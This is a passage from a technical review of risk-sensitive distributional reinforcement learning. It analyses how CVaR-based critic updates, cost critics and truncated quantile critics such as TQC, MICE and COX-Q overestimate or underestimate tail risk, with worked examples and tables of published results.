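The update scores every action at $s'$ by the average of its lowest $\alpha N$ atoms and picks the action with the highest score. It copies all $N$ atoms of that action, discounts them and adds the reward to each. Training then moves the atoms for $(s,a)$ towards these targets. Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, trace the rule to the IQN paper and to Keramati and colleagues. Practical versions use one target network, a slower-changing copy of the critic, both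 to score the actions and to supply the atoms.

Suppose the robot earns a reward of −1 for driving from the depot to the yard gate, where it can take the road or one shortcut. The critic has ten atoms, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. Ten lucky trips have left all of the shortcut's atoms at 10, although the lowest should be at −20. The shortcut scores 10 and the road 6, so the update uses the shortcut's atoms and produces ten targets of 8.9. Correct atoms for the shortcut would produce one target of −20.8 and nine of 8.9, which gives a CVaR of −5.95.

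Even the road, the better choice at the gate, has a CVaR of only 4.94 measured from the depot. If the depot also has a canal path with a known CVaR of 6, the robot should take that path, but it drives to the yard instead. One step further back, with another reward of −1, the same ten lucky trips produce targets of 7.8.

Taking the maximum in the update introduces the optimism, because it favors actions whose lowest atoms are estimated too high. Discounting and adding the reward preserve most of this error, and the next update selects again among estimates that already contain it.

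### How the bias accumulates

A simple recursion shows how large the total can become. Suppose that every state offers $m$ actions with the same true CVaR, and that each estimate has an independent error spread evenly between $-e$ and $+e$. By Thrun and Schwartz's formula, each maximum then adds

$$c = e\,\frac{m-1}{m+1}$$

on average. If the estimates at the next state already have an average bias of $B_k$, the new estimates have a bias of

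$$B_{k+1} = \gamma\,(B_k + c), \qquad \text{which settles at} \qquad B = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,c .$$

With $m = 5$, $e = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, each choice adds 0.67. Starting from zero, the bias reaches 6.3 after 10 rounds of updates and 42 after 100, and eventually settles at 66. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it would settle at 6. The limit is proportional to $c$, so if choosing by the tail makes the selection bias two and a half times as large as choosing by the mean does, as in the earlier example with ten identical actions, the accumulated bias is also two and a half times as large.

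The figure of 66 is illustrative, and several of its assumptions inflate it. Real actions are rarely all equal, and a network that shares weights makes correlated errors, which lowers $c$. Episodes also end, and the final reward anchors the last estimates. The recursion also assumes that each error shifts an action's whole distribution up or down, that rewards and transitions are fixed, and that no later experience corrects anything.

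A uniform bias would not change the ranking of actions, although it could still make a robot stop or continue wrongly if it is meant to stop when its best CVaR falls below a limit. Thrun and Schwartz show that accumulated bias can also destroy the ranking. In tasks where the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal, the correct value is multiplied by $\gamma$ for each step away from the goal. If every update adds $c$, states further from the goal can look as good as nearer ones, and Thrun and Schwartz expect learning to fail once $\gamma$ exceeds $1/(1+c)$. For five actions and $e = 0.1$, that limit is 0.94.

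They tested this with a simulated robot that had five actions and had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. With their most successful function approximator, learning failed completely at discount factors of 0.98 and above. With one of the poorer ones, learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no correct value could exceed 1. These were estimates of mean returns, but the same maximum and recursion apply to CVaR.

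Thrun and Schwartz suggest using more observed rewards in each target. If the target contains $n$ observed rewards before the critic's estimate, the bias in the recursion settles at $\gamma^n c/(1-\gamma^n)$. For $n = 5$ this is 13 instead of 66. However, longer targets are noisier, and the extra rewards reflect the actions the agent took when it collected the data, which its current policy might avoid.

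### Fixed rewards and random transitions

The recursion multiplies the bias by $\gamma$ at each step because discounting a return and adding a fixed reward don't change which outcomes are the worst:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(r + \gamma Z) = r + \gamma\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(Z) .$$

No such rule holds for random transitions. They mix the outcomes of several next states, and the worst fifth of the mixture is not usually made up of the worst fifth from each. Suppose that a trip leads with equal probability to a road that always returns 6 or to the shortcut, which returns −20 (a crash) one time in ten and 10 otherwise. The CVaRs at $\alpha = 0.2$ are 6 and −5, which average 0.5. But the worst fifth of all trips contains every crash (5% of trips) and another 15% that return 6, so the true CVaR is −0.5. Random rewards cause the same difficulty.

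For this reason, the update has to copy the whole distribution and not just its CVaR, and an error can change size from one estimate to the next. If the critic's estimate leaves out all of the shortcut's crashes, it overestimates the shortcut's CVaR by 15. One step earlier, where half the trips lead to the road, the estimated CVaR is 6 instead of −0.5, an error of 6.5.

Errors outside the tail can matter too. Suppose that one trip in five leads to a state where every return is worse than any return elsewhere. The worst fifth of trips are then the ones that reach that state, so the CVaR one step earlier depends on the mean of all returns from it. A critic could estimate the bad state's CVaR exactly but still produce an optimistic CVaR for the state before, because it overestimates the bad state's mean.

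Random transitions can also dampen the bias. If the errors shift the distributions at different next states by different random amounts, their mixture becomes more spread out, which makes its estimated tail worse. The average bias that a single update passes on is then at most what the recursion predicts.

### Actors trained by gradient

A robot that can steer at any angle cannot score every possible action. Actor-critic methods add a second network, the actor, which outputs an action, and training adjusts the actor to raise the critic's score. *Every minute counts* (2026) uses the CVaR of a quantile critic as this score to control the power output of a wind farm. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker* (2026) also uses CVaR as the score to choose hedges, but computes it from the lower of two critics' estimates at each quantile. Its score averages the tail risk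 over states drawn from past experience, as a substitute for the CVaR of a whole episode.

No maximum over a list of actions appears in such an algorithm, but the gradient has a similar effect. Write the critic's estimate for action $a$ as $g(a) + h(a)$, where $g$ is the true CVaR and $h$ the error. A small gradient step of size $\eta$ moves the action by $\eta\,(g' + h')$, which changes the error by about

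$$\eta\,\big(g'h' + (h')^{2}\big) .$$

If the slope of the error averages zero and is unrelated to the slope of the true CVaR, the first term averages zero. The second term is never negative, so each step moves the actor, on average, towards actions whose CVaR the critic overestimates. The actor may converge to a nearby peak of the estimate instead of the highest one, which limits the bias but doesn't remove it.

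Many actors also choose partly at random, with a preference for actions that score well. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* shows that if the critic's errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, lowering the target by $\beta\sigma$ prevents overestimation for such an agent as long as $\beta$ is at least $\sigma/(2\lambda)$, where the temperature $\lambda$ sets how random the choices are. The required correction therefore grows as the agent comes closer to always picking the highest-scoring action.

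An agent that learns online, from its own ongoing experience, can partly correct this error because it tries the actions that it overestimates. If the robot keeps using the lucky shortcut, it will crash after ten more trips on average, and training will then lower the estimate. Correcting the tail takes longer than correcting the mean and requires real crashes. A disaster with a probability of 1% takes a hundred episodes to occur on average. The depot's estimate stays too high until training recomputes its targets. Underestimates can last much longer, because the robot avoids those routes and collects no new data about them.

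This remedy is unavailable in offline learning, where the agent learns from a fixed record, such as logs of other drivers. Its actor can move towards actions that nobody in the record took, and no crash can reveal an error in their estimated risk until someone deploys the agent. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) points out that the danger is greatest for cost critics. Errors in a reward critic do no harm as long as the order of the actions is right, but an agent compares its estimated cost with a budget, so an estimate that is too low can make an unsafe policy look acceptable. To counter this, the paper's method raises each cost estimate in proportion to the disagreement among several critics, as the algorithm CAL also does.

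### Cost critics and the MICE algorithm

The same argument applies to costs in reverse, so a target built from the lowest estimated cost is too low on average. A cost limit also favors low estimates, even when the agent doesn't choose the lowest one. If several actions have a true cost of 30 and the limit is 25, only those whose cost the critic underestimates by at least 5 will pass, and the agent then picks the most rewarding of them.

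*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap between estimated and actual cost during training for two established algorithms that maximize reward while keeping expected cost below a limit. CPO (constrained policy optimization) makes only small policy changes that should respect the limit, while PID Lagrangian adjusts a penalty on cost according to whether the policy exceeds the limit. For various states, the paper compared the critic's estimate with the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes under the current policy. The estimates were consistently and clearly too low in every environment shown.

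This is good evidence that the estimates are too low, but it does not show that selection is the cause. Both algorithms train the cost critic on episodes from the current policy, so the critic's targets contain no minimum over actions, and only the policy update favors low estimates. A critic that starts near zero or lags behind a changing policy would also underestimate cost where costs are high. Gao and colleagues note in an appendix that a random starting value is probably below the true cost in such regions. They measured mean costs rather than CVaR.

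Their correction, MICE, keeps a memory of states where the previous policy incurred a cost. It adds an artificial cost $c^{I}$ to the target for any state that resembles them:

$$\text{target} = c + \beta\,c^{I} + \gamma\,Q_C(s',a'), \qquad c^{I} = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{\xi}{\ell_i^{2} + \xi}} .$$

Here $c$ is the actual cost of the step, $Q_C$ is the critic's cost estimate, $\ell_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th nearest stored state and $\xi$ is 0.001, so only close matches add much. The algorithm rescales $c^{I}$ before using it. It raises the weight $\beta$ when the critic's estimate is below the cost observed on sampled trajectories and lowers it when the estimate is above. The formula for $\beta$ also contains a factor $\gamma^{n}$, where $n$ counts the updates, so the artificial cost fades away, as the convergence proof requires. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the factor falls below 1%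 after about 460 updates, even if the bias remains. The proof also assumes that the critic stores a separate value for every state and action, which a neural network does not.

Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four tasks in which simulated robots run under a speed limit, with six random seeds each. MICE broke the cost limit much less often than the algorithms it builds on and earned similar rewards. In the running tasks, it stayed within the limit throughout training. The gap between estimated and true cost shrank to nearly zero.

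Two comparisons suggest that the memory does more than make the agent generally cautious. Replacing the artificial cost with a constant reduced the reward, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. Training two cost critics and using the higher estimate reduced the underestimation but did not eliminate it, which Gao and colleagues attribute to correlated errors in the two networks. But the memory contains only dangers the agent has already met, so it would add nothing to the cost of a shortcut the robot had taken ten times without crashing, unless the place looked like one where it had crashed before.

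### Does learning a distribution reduce overestimation?

Duan, Guan and colleagues (2020), in *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic*, argue that a critic that learns the whole return distribution overestimates less than one that learns only the mean. Their algorithm, DSAC, models the return as a normal distribution with mean $Q$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Fitting this distribution to the targets changes the mean in proportion to

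$$\frac{\text{target} - Q}{\sigma^{2}} ,$$

whereas an ordinary critic uses the same difference without the division. The overestimation added by a single update is therefore smaller by a factor of $\sigma^{2}$. DSAC keeps $\sigma$ at 1 or above, so the factor never increases the bias.

The argument applies to only one update. Dividing by $\sigma^{2}$ also slows the correction of existing errors, and it does not lower the target, as truncation does by discarding the highest atoms. If each state and action has its own estimate, that estimate stops changing once it equals the average target, whatever the value of $\sigma$. Repeated updates would then reach the same biased value more slowly.

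Smaller steps can still help indirectly by averaging over more targets. This makes the estimates less noisy, so taking the maximum adds less bias. In a network with shared weights, the division also gives noisy states less influence. Experiments are needed to measure how much this helps.

Duan and colleagues compared estimated with actual mean returns on four simulated walking and running tasks. The table gives the average bias over five runs as a percentage of the true value. Positive numbers are overestimates. All four algorithms are versions of soft actor-critic, a method that rewards the agent for acting partly at random.

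| Critic | Humanoid | Ant | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ordinary critic | +15.9 | +9.2 | +943.8 | +1.6 |
| DSAC | +5.3 | +3.5 | +17.7 | −0.3 |
| Lower of two critics | −10.2 | −4.1 | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| Double Q-learning | −4.6 | −16.7 | −12.8 | −0.3 |

DSAC reduced the overestimation on every task, but some remained on three. The very large figure for the single critic on Walker2d varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 684 percentage points, so it is a poor guide to the typical size of the improvement. DSAC also limits how far a target can lie from the mean when it updates $\sigma$, and its performance was generally worse without this limit, so the comparison does not test the division by $\sigma^{2}$ alone.

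None of these figures concerns the tail. For a normal distribution, CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ is $Q - 2.06\,\sigma$, so an agent that maximized it would favor actions whose $\sigma$ is too small as well as those whose $Q$ is too large. The limit on the targets makes this worse for rare disasters because, with a limit of 10, a return 100 below the mean affects $\sigma$ only as much as one 10 below. Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, tested learned distributions on simple video games and found that 40–95% of the strongest differences in risk that trained critics estimated between actions were false. Risk-sensitive training did not solve the problem.

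### A wrong objective, even with perfect estimates

The CVaR-greedy update has another fault that is easy to confuse with selection bias. Lim and Malik prove that the update can converge to a policy that is optimal under neither of the two standard definitions of CVaR for a sequence of decisions. Static CVaR is the average of the worst $\alpha$ fraction of total returns, counted from the start. Dynamic CVaR applies the measure again at every step, to the reward plus the discounted dynamic CVaR of the next state.

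An example based on theirs shows how the update can fail to find the policy with the best static CVaR. Half of all trips earn 1 and end. On the other half, the robot has earned nothing and must choose between a guaranteed 0.01 and a coin flip that earns 0 or 1. At $\alpha = 0.3$, the coin flip has a CVaR of 0, so the update selects the guaranteed 0.01, and the whole trip has a CVaR of 0.01. If the robot always flipped the coin, only a quarter of trips would earn nothing, so the worst 30% would include some that earn 1, and the CVaR of the whole trip would be about 0.17.

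Every estimate in this example is exact. The robot's estimated and actual CVaR are both 0.01, so the risk underestimate is zero even though the policy is poor. In a test with known answers, Lim and Malik found that the fault made the agent too cautious late in an episode, because the update ignores rewards the agent has already collected.

The update can also differ from dynamic CVaR. In another of Lim and Malik's examples, the robot chooses at the start between a certain reward of 0.01 and a gamble that yields nothing only if two coin flips in a row go badly. Dynamic CVaR at $\alpha = 0.3$ counts only the bad outcome of each flip, so it values the gamble at 0. The update applies CVaR to the combined distribution of both flips, which gives the gamble a value of 0.17, so the robot takes it.

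For static CVaR, Lim and Malik propose that the agent track a threshold $\nu$, which starts at the $\alpha$-quantile of the return for the best first action and becomes $(\nu - r)/\gamma$ after each reward. At each later step, the agent picks the action with the smallest estimated average shortfall below the threshold, $\mathbb{E}[(\nu - Z)^{+}]$. On simulated and real stock-option data, policies trained this way had better CVaR than policies trained with the standard update. On the Atari game Asterix, an agent trained with the standard update did worse than a risk-neutral agent even by CVaR. Lim and Malik prove that, under certain conditions, the optimal return distributions are a fixed point of their update, but they leave open whether training converges to it.

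This corrects the objective, but the agent still chooses actions using a learned estimate. A shortcut with no recorded crash may have an estimated shortfall of zero, the lowest possible, and the update will copy its distribution as before. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* describes another effect of such errors in an agent that also takes past rewards into account. If the agent estimates zero shortfall for every action, it treats them all as equally good and picks one at random.

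Kim and Min (2026), in *Predictive CVaR Q-Learning*, also optimize static CVaR and also track how much return the agent still needs to reach its threshold, the residual budget $y$. They replace the single shortfall estimate with two functions of the state, the budget and the action. One, $g$, is the probability that the remaining return will be at most $y$. The other, $f$, is the average remaining return when outcomes above $y$ count as zero. Both have simple recursions,

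$$g_t = \mathbb{E}[g_{t+1}], \qquad f_t = \mathbb{E}[f_{t+1} + g_{t+1} R_t] ,$$

and the agent picks the action with the largest $f - g\,y$, which equals minus the average shortfall. Earlier methods of this kind gave the agent a single reward at the end of the episode, and for most episodes that reward was zero. With the new recursion, each reward affects the estimates as it arrives, weighted by the probability that the episode ends in the tail.

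In a short decision problem at $\alpha = 0.1$, the learned policy reached a CVaR of 2.45, compared with 2.50 for the best possible policy and 1.96 for a risk-neutral one. In a grid of obstacles, the learned policy reached −55.8, compared with −53.3 for the best possible policy and −58.4 for the risk-neutral one. Learning was also steadier than with the single reward at the end. Kim and Min used tables instead of neural networks in both tests.

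The targets for $f$ and $g$ still use the next action that looks best under the current estimates, so selection bias can enter there. For example, if the agent has never seen a crash on a shortcut, both functions can be zero, which gives the shortcut a score of zero, the highest any true distribution allows. Kim and Min report the CVaR their policies achieved but not the CVaR the learned functions predicted, so their experiments don't show how large the remaining bias is.

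An agent can avoid bootstrapping by adjusting its policy directly from the returns of complete episodes. But the standard version of this method learns only from the worst $\alpha$ fraction of episodes, as Luo and Delage (2026) explain in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, so at $\alpha = 0.05$ it discards 95 of every 100 episodes.

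## Cutting off quantiles: truncated critics and the choice of tail

Bootstrapping propagates any overestimation in the targets, so one remedy is to lower them. Truncated Quantile Critics (TQC; Kuznetsov et al., 2020) does this by deleting the highest target atoms and training on the rest. It was designed for agents that maximize the mean return. A risk-averse agent uses the lowest atoms, and deleting the highest ones affects those quite differently from the mean.

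### The TQC algorithm

TQC has one actor and $N$ critics with $M$ atoms each. A training step starts from a stored transition, in which the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, earned reward $r$ and reached $s'$:

1. The actor picks an action $a'$ for the next state.
2. The target networks of all $N$ critics output their atoms for $(s',a')$. The algorithm pools these $NM$ atoms and sorts them from lowest, $z_{(1)}$, to highest, $z_{(NM)}$.
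3. It drops the $dN$ highest atoms and keeps the $kN$ lowest, where $k = M - d$.
4. It turns each remaining atom into a target,
$$y_i = r + \gamma\,\big[z_{(i)} - \lambda \log \pi(a'|s')\big], \qquad i = 1,\dots,kN .$$
The term with the temperature $\lambda$ is the bonus for random behavior that TQC takes over from soft actor-critic.
5. Every critic moves its $M$ atoms towards the quantiles of this one set of targets, using a smoothed version of QR-DQN's asymmetric loss.
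6. The actor changes its policy to raise the average of all $NM$ atoms for its own action, plus the same bonus.

The usual five critics, with 25 atoms each, give a pool of 125 atoms. With $d = 2$, the algorithm drops 10 of them, or 8%, and trains every critic on the other 115.

The actor's objective includes all the atoms because the critics have already learned from truncated targets, and truncating again would apply the same pessimism twice. *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, by contrast, trains the actor on the pessimistic value too.

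Because the atoms are pooled before the cut, a critic with unusually high estimates loses more of them than the others do. Kuznetsov and colleagues found that, for a typical state and action, one of the five critics supplied about 35% of the dropped atoms and another only 9%. Averaged over all states, each supplied about a fifth, so no critic was too high everywhere. The protection is limited because the cut drops only ten atoms and each critic has 25. If four critics put every atom at 0 and the fifth puts every atom at 50, the cut lowers the pooled mean only from 10 to 6.5.

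### The original experiments

Kuznetsov and colleagues first tested TQC on a problem with one state, a single continuous action between −1 and 1, and noisy rewards. They trained critics on one sampled reward for each of 50 evenly spaced actions and repeated this with 100 random seeds. They compared TQC with taking the average or the minimum of several critics. For each method they measured the average error over all actions (the bias) and how much the error varied from action to action (the variance), which causes the optimizer's curse. TQC had the smallest bias and the lowest variance. But with only one state, every action leads to the same truncated distribution, so truncation lowers all the values equally. The experiment therefore could not show how truncation affects the ranking of actions whose later returns have different spreads.

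They then compared TQC with three established algorithms on five simulated robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. TrulyPPO learns only from data that its current policy has just collected. TD3 and SAC (soft actor-critic) reuse older data, and both use the lower of two critics' estimates in their targets. The table gives average returns in thousands over ten seeds:

| Robot | Atoms dropped per critic | TrulyPPO | TD3 | SAC | TQC |
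|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 5 | 1.98 | 3.31 | 2.86 | 3.71 |
| HalfCheetah | 0 | 5.78 | 15.12 | 12.41 | 18.09 |
| Walker2d | 2 | 4.00 | 5.11 | 5.76 | 7.03 |
| Ant | 2 | −0.01 | 5.68 | 6.16 | 8.01 |
| Humanoid | 2 | 5.86 | 5.40 | 7.76 | 9.54 |

These were the best published results for most of the robots in 2020, but truncation explains only part of them. On HalfCheetah, TQC did best with no truncation, so its lead there must come from the other changes, which include larger networks, quantile critics and five critics instead of two. When Kuznetsov and colleagues added the changes one at a time on Humanoid and Walker2d, quantile critics and the extra critics both improved returns, while truncation mainly made the results steadier. They also chose $d$ separately for each robot, and training with five critics took more than three times as long as training SAC.

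### Whether critics still need pessimism

TQC is still in use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* teaches it as a way to control overestimation, and *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) includes it as one of three distributional alternatives to an ordinary critic. In *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments*, Debes and Tuytelaars (2026) train critics that also learn how the return changes with the action. They draw samples from two such critics and discard the highest to counter overestimation, as in TQC.

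Other work suggests that changing the network's design may make pessimism unnecessary. *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (2024) cites a finding by Nauman and colleagues that layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard range, improves performance without overestimation and so removes the need for pessimistic targets. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) also cites Nauman and colleagues, but for the weaker conclusion that layer normalization helps value estimation "albeit with overestimation". *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) notes that TD3's pessimistic minimum over two critics can underestimate values, and replaces it with an adjustable mixture of pessimistic and optimistic estimates.

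The case for pessimism is stronger when the agent cannot try out the actions it overestimates. *A Tutorial* (2025), a guide to offline reinforcement learning theory, concludes that an agent often needs pessimism when its data cover only some of the possible states and actions. All of this work concerns mean values and average scores, so an agent that does not need pessimism by those measures could still underestimate its tail risk.

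### What truncation does to the lower tail

Suppose the critics agree and represent the true return distribution exactly. Removing the top fraction $c$ of a normal distribution lowers its mean by

$$\frac{\varphi(q)}{1-c}$$

standard deviations, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $q$ the point above which the fraction $c$ lies. For $c = 0.08$, $q$ is 1.41 and the mean falls by 0.16 standard deviations. More data reduce the optimism that the cut is meant to offset, but the cut itself stays the same size at every update.

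The lower tail moves much less. What was the worst 4.6% of the original distribution becomes the worst 5% of the truncated one, and in general

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(Z_{\text{kept}}) = \mathrm{CVaR}_{(1-c)\alpha}(Z) .$$

At $\alpha = 0.05$, an 8% cut lowers the CVaR of a standard normal return from −2.06 to −2.10, a change of 0.035. In the earlier example with ten identical actions and 100 episodes each, the selection bias was 0.15 for an agent that chose by the mean and 0.38 for one that chose by CVaR. The same cut would offset the whole bias in the mean but less than a tenth of the bias in CVaR.

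Repeated cuts can push the estimate much too low. Suppose every step adds an independent normal reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $\gamma = 0.99$. The true return then has a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 7.1 and a CVaR of −14.6 at $\alpha = 0.05$. If each update removes the top 8% of the next state's distribution, the learned mean settles more than 30 below the true one. The learned standard deviation settles at less than half its true value, because each update removes part of the spread that later rewards create. The learned CVaR is therefore far too low but too close to the learned mean. These figures assume there is no overestimation for the cuts to offset.

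Lowering every estimate by the same amount would not change how an agent ranks its actions, but truncation lowers each estimate by an amount that depends on how widely its atoms are spread, whether the spread comes from randomness in outcomes or disagreement between critics. For the robot's shortcut with a known one-in-ten crash rate, removing the top 8% raises the crash probability to 10.9% and lowers the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ from −5 to −6.3. For the shortcut with ten lucky trips, all the atoms are at 10, so dropping the highest does not change the estimate, even though this is the estimate that most needs correcting.

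*Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests that a distributional critic can also help an agent avoid actions with rare but severe delays. An ordinary quantile critic is at least trained to estimate the real tail, but a truncated one is not, so a robot that stops when its CVaR falls below zero should not calculate that CVaR from TQC's atoms.

### Which end to cut

Truncation should remove the optimistic end of the distribution, which is the top for returns and the bottom for costs. Cutting the wrong end can reverse a decision. If a designer removed the lowest 8% of returns as outliers, the known shortcut's crash rate would appear to be 2.2% instead of 10%, and its CVaR would rise from −5 to 6.7. The road's CVaR would rise only from 6 to 6.3, so the robot would take the shortcut instead of the road.

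*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) applies this rule to an agent with separate critics for reward and cost. Its algorithm, COX-Q, pools the atoms of five reward critics and drops the top $k_r$, and pools the atoms of five cost critics and drops the bottom $k_c$. The algorithm also uses an exploration rule that steers the agent toward high rewards while limiting the cost incurred during data collection. When the estimated cost exceeds the limit, the rule avoids directions that would raise the cost or lower the reward.

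The cost cut has the same weaknesses as the reward cut. It raises the mean cost more than the average of the highest costs, and it has no effect on an action whose cost atoms are all zero because no accident has occurred.

Li and colleagues tested COX-Q on three benchmarks but cut cost atoms on only one of them:

| Benchmark | Task | $k_r$ | $k_c$ | Atoms per critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Velocity | Four robots move under a speed limit | 2 | 5 | 25 |
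| Safe Navigation | Two robots reach goals, press buttons or push objects among hazards | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| SMARTS | A car drives in traffic | 1 | 0 | 25 |

If these numbers are per critic, as in TQC, the Safe Velocity setting removes a fifth of the cost atoms. For normally distributed costs, that raises the mean by 0.35 standard deviations per update. On this benchmark, COX-Q earned high returns and soon reached test costs near zero, well below the limit, which the paper gives as 5 in one place and 25 in another. The humanoid task provides little evidence about safety, because none of the comparison algorithms made the humanoid walk fast enough to break the speed limit.

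On Safe Navigation, rewards for reaching a goal and costs for hitting a hazard are both rare, and Li and colleagues found that dropping too many atoms can slow learning. They kept the pooled critics but dropped no atoms, and trained the actor on a CVaR-based upper estimate of cost. The error in the estimated cost converged to zero during training, while the other off-policy algorithms were either too pessimistic or unstable. Since nothing was truncated, this result is evidence only for pooling. Early in training, COX-Q underestimated cost and exceeded the limit, and Li and colleagues regard this underestimation as the main obstacle in tasks with rare costs.

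The driving benchmark had three scenarios and a cost limit close to zero. The table gives collisions and timeouts (episodes in which the car did not reach its goal within a minute) in 2,000 test episodes. SACLag adds a cost penalty to SAC, and TQC-ORAC combines TQC critics with an earlier exploration rule.

| Scenario | | SACLag | CAL | TQC-ORAC | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | Collisions | 194 | 186 | 97 | 99 |
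| | Timeouts | 2 | 1 | 887 | 0 |
| Intersection | Collisions | 33 | 23 | 18 | 12 |
| | Timeouts | 0 | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| T-junction | Collisions | 55 | 36 | 28 | 21 |
| | Timeouts | 0 | 17 | 86 | 5 |

Both algorithms with TQC critics had fewer collisions than the others, though Li and colleagues trained each algorithm only once per scenario. TQC-ORAC and COX-Q differ in how they explore, so truncation cannot have caused the timeouts. COX-Q had at most about half as many accidents as TQC-ORAC while collecting data, but CAL had even fewer in all three scenarios.

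Ablations on the first two benchmarks compared COX-Q with versions that used a different exploration rule or none. All of them earned higher returns than the other algorithms, which Li and colleagues credit to the TQC critics. No version changed $k_r$ or $k_c$ with everything else fixed, so the benefit of cutting cost atoms is still unmeasured. Li and colleagues also warn that training every critic on the same pooled targets may make the critics agree too closely about unfamiliar actions, which would make their disagreement a less reliable sign of estimation uncertainty.

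### Does using CVaR reduce overestimation?

CVaR itself averages only the lowest atoms, so it may look as if a risk-averse agent already has its own form of truncation. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *RMIX*, make this argument for teams of agents that play battles in the video game StarCraft II. Each agent picks the action with the highest estimated CVaR, and a second network combines the agents' CVaRs into a team value for training. Qiu and colleagues define the bias after an update as

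$$\Psi_{\alpha} = \gamma\,\Big(\max_{u} C^{\text{tot}}(s',u) - \max_{u} Q^{\text{tot}}(s',u)\Big) ,$$

where $u$ is the team's joint action, $C^{\text{tot}}$ is the team value computed from CVaRs and $Q^{\text{tot}}$ is the one computed from means. They prove that the expected bias falls as $\alpha$ falls, and that it is negative for some $\alpha$. They conclude that the risk level can turn overestimation into underestimation.

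The result compares a CVaR with a mean. CVaR can never exceed the mean of the same distribution, so $\Psi_{\alpha}$ would be zero or negative even if every estimate were perfect. Measuring the error in estimated tail risk requires comparing estimated CVaR with true CVaR. In the example with ten identical actions, the true mean is 0, the true CVaR is −2.06 and the estimated CVaR of the chosen action averages about −1.63. That estimate is about 1.63 below the true mean, which *RMIX* counts as underestimation, but it is about 0.43 above the true CVaR and therefore too optimistic about tail risk.

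Lowering $\alpha$ has opposite effects on the two errors, making $\Psi_{\alpha}$ more negative but increasing the selection bias in those ten estimates.

The proof also contains a step that fails in general, because it writes CVaR as the mean multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. No such number exists for the shortcut, which has a mean of 7 and a CVaR of −5. The inequality between CVaR and the mean does not depend on this step.

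RMIX won more often than the algorithms it was compared with in six StarCraft scenarios, with five seeds each. In two of these scenarios, Qiu and colleagues also tried fixed risk levels between 0.1 and 1. These versions did better than QMIX, a similar method based on means, but learned more slowly than the full method, which adjusts the risk level during play. Caution may well help in these battles, where losing units early puts a team at a disadvantage. But win rates do not measure the accuracy of the CVaR estimates, which would be hard to check. The agents share one reward, so RMIX trains each agent's return distribution with the agent's own CVaR estimate in place of a reward. The resulting distribution does not describe observable returns.

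### Choosing the number of dropped atoms

The best number of atoms to drop per critic, $d$, depends on the task. With 25 atoms per critic, the best $d$ for TQC on MuJoCo ranged from 0 to 5. Kuznetsov, Grishin and colleagues (2021), in *Automating Control of Overestimation Bias for Reinforcement Learning*, found best values from 2 to 5 on PyBullet, another physics simulator, where they used two critics. The best value rose from 0 on MuJoCo to 2 on PyBullet for HalfCheetah, and from 2 to 5 for Walker2d. The fraction dropped matters more than the number of atoms. In the 2020 paper, Kuznetsov and colleagues varied the atoms per critic from 15 to 50 while keeping the fraction roughly constant, and the learning curves were indistinguishable.

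Two methods set $d$ during training by comparing estimated with observed returns. Dorka, Welschehold and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptively Calibrated Critic Estimates for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, start at $d = 2.5$ and update it about every 1,000 steps, using roughly the latest 5,000 states and actions. Their rule amounts to

$$d \leftarrow d + 0.1\,\frac{\text{average of (estimate} - \text{observed return)}}{\text{average size of this difference}} ,$$

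with $d$ limited to values between 0 and 5. Fractions are possible because the algorithm rounds only the total number of dropped atoms, $5d$. On six MuJoCo tasks, none of the fixed values 0, 2 and 5 worked well everywhere. With $d = 0$, performance was much worse on three tasks and unstable on Ant, while $d = 5$ could compete with the adaptive rule on only two. The adaptive rule also had a lower average value error than any of the fixed settings. The value it chose differed between tasks and changed during training.

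AdaTQC, the method in the other 2021 paper, adjusts the total number of dropped atoms every 50,000 steps, dropping one more if the average estimate is too high and one fewer if it is too low. It performs about as well as the second-best of six fixed settings. Kuznetsov, Grishin and colleagues acknowledge that an average can hide opposite errors in different states. They also found that a bias near zero does not guarantee the best performance. When they applied the same rule to two other algorithms, it reduced the bias on one task for each but led to lower scores than some fixed settings with a larger bias.

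When a critic drops too few atoms, its estimates stay above the observed returns, keep rising while performance stalls, or exceed the largest return the task allows. When it drops too many, its estimates stay below the observed returns, and the agent learns slowly or ignores rare rewards. For a cost critic, dropping too few atoms leaves estimated costs below the observed ones, while dropping too many leaves them above and can make the agent give up tasks it could complete safely.

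These checks use mean returns, so neither adaptive rule applies directly to CVaR. A single observed return is an unbiased, if noisy, estimate of the mean, but it provides little information about the average of the worst 5% of returns, so checking the tail takes many complete episodes.

If such a check shows that CVaR is too high, dropping more atoms is an inefficient way to correct it. The selection bias in the ten-action example was 0.38 standard deviations. Lowering the CVaR of a normal return at $\alpha = 0.05$ by that much with a single cut would require removing 62% of the atoms, which would also lower the mean by a full standard deviation.

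## Using disagreement among several critics as a safety margin

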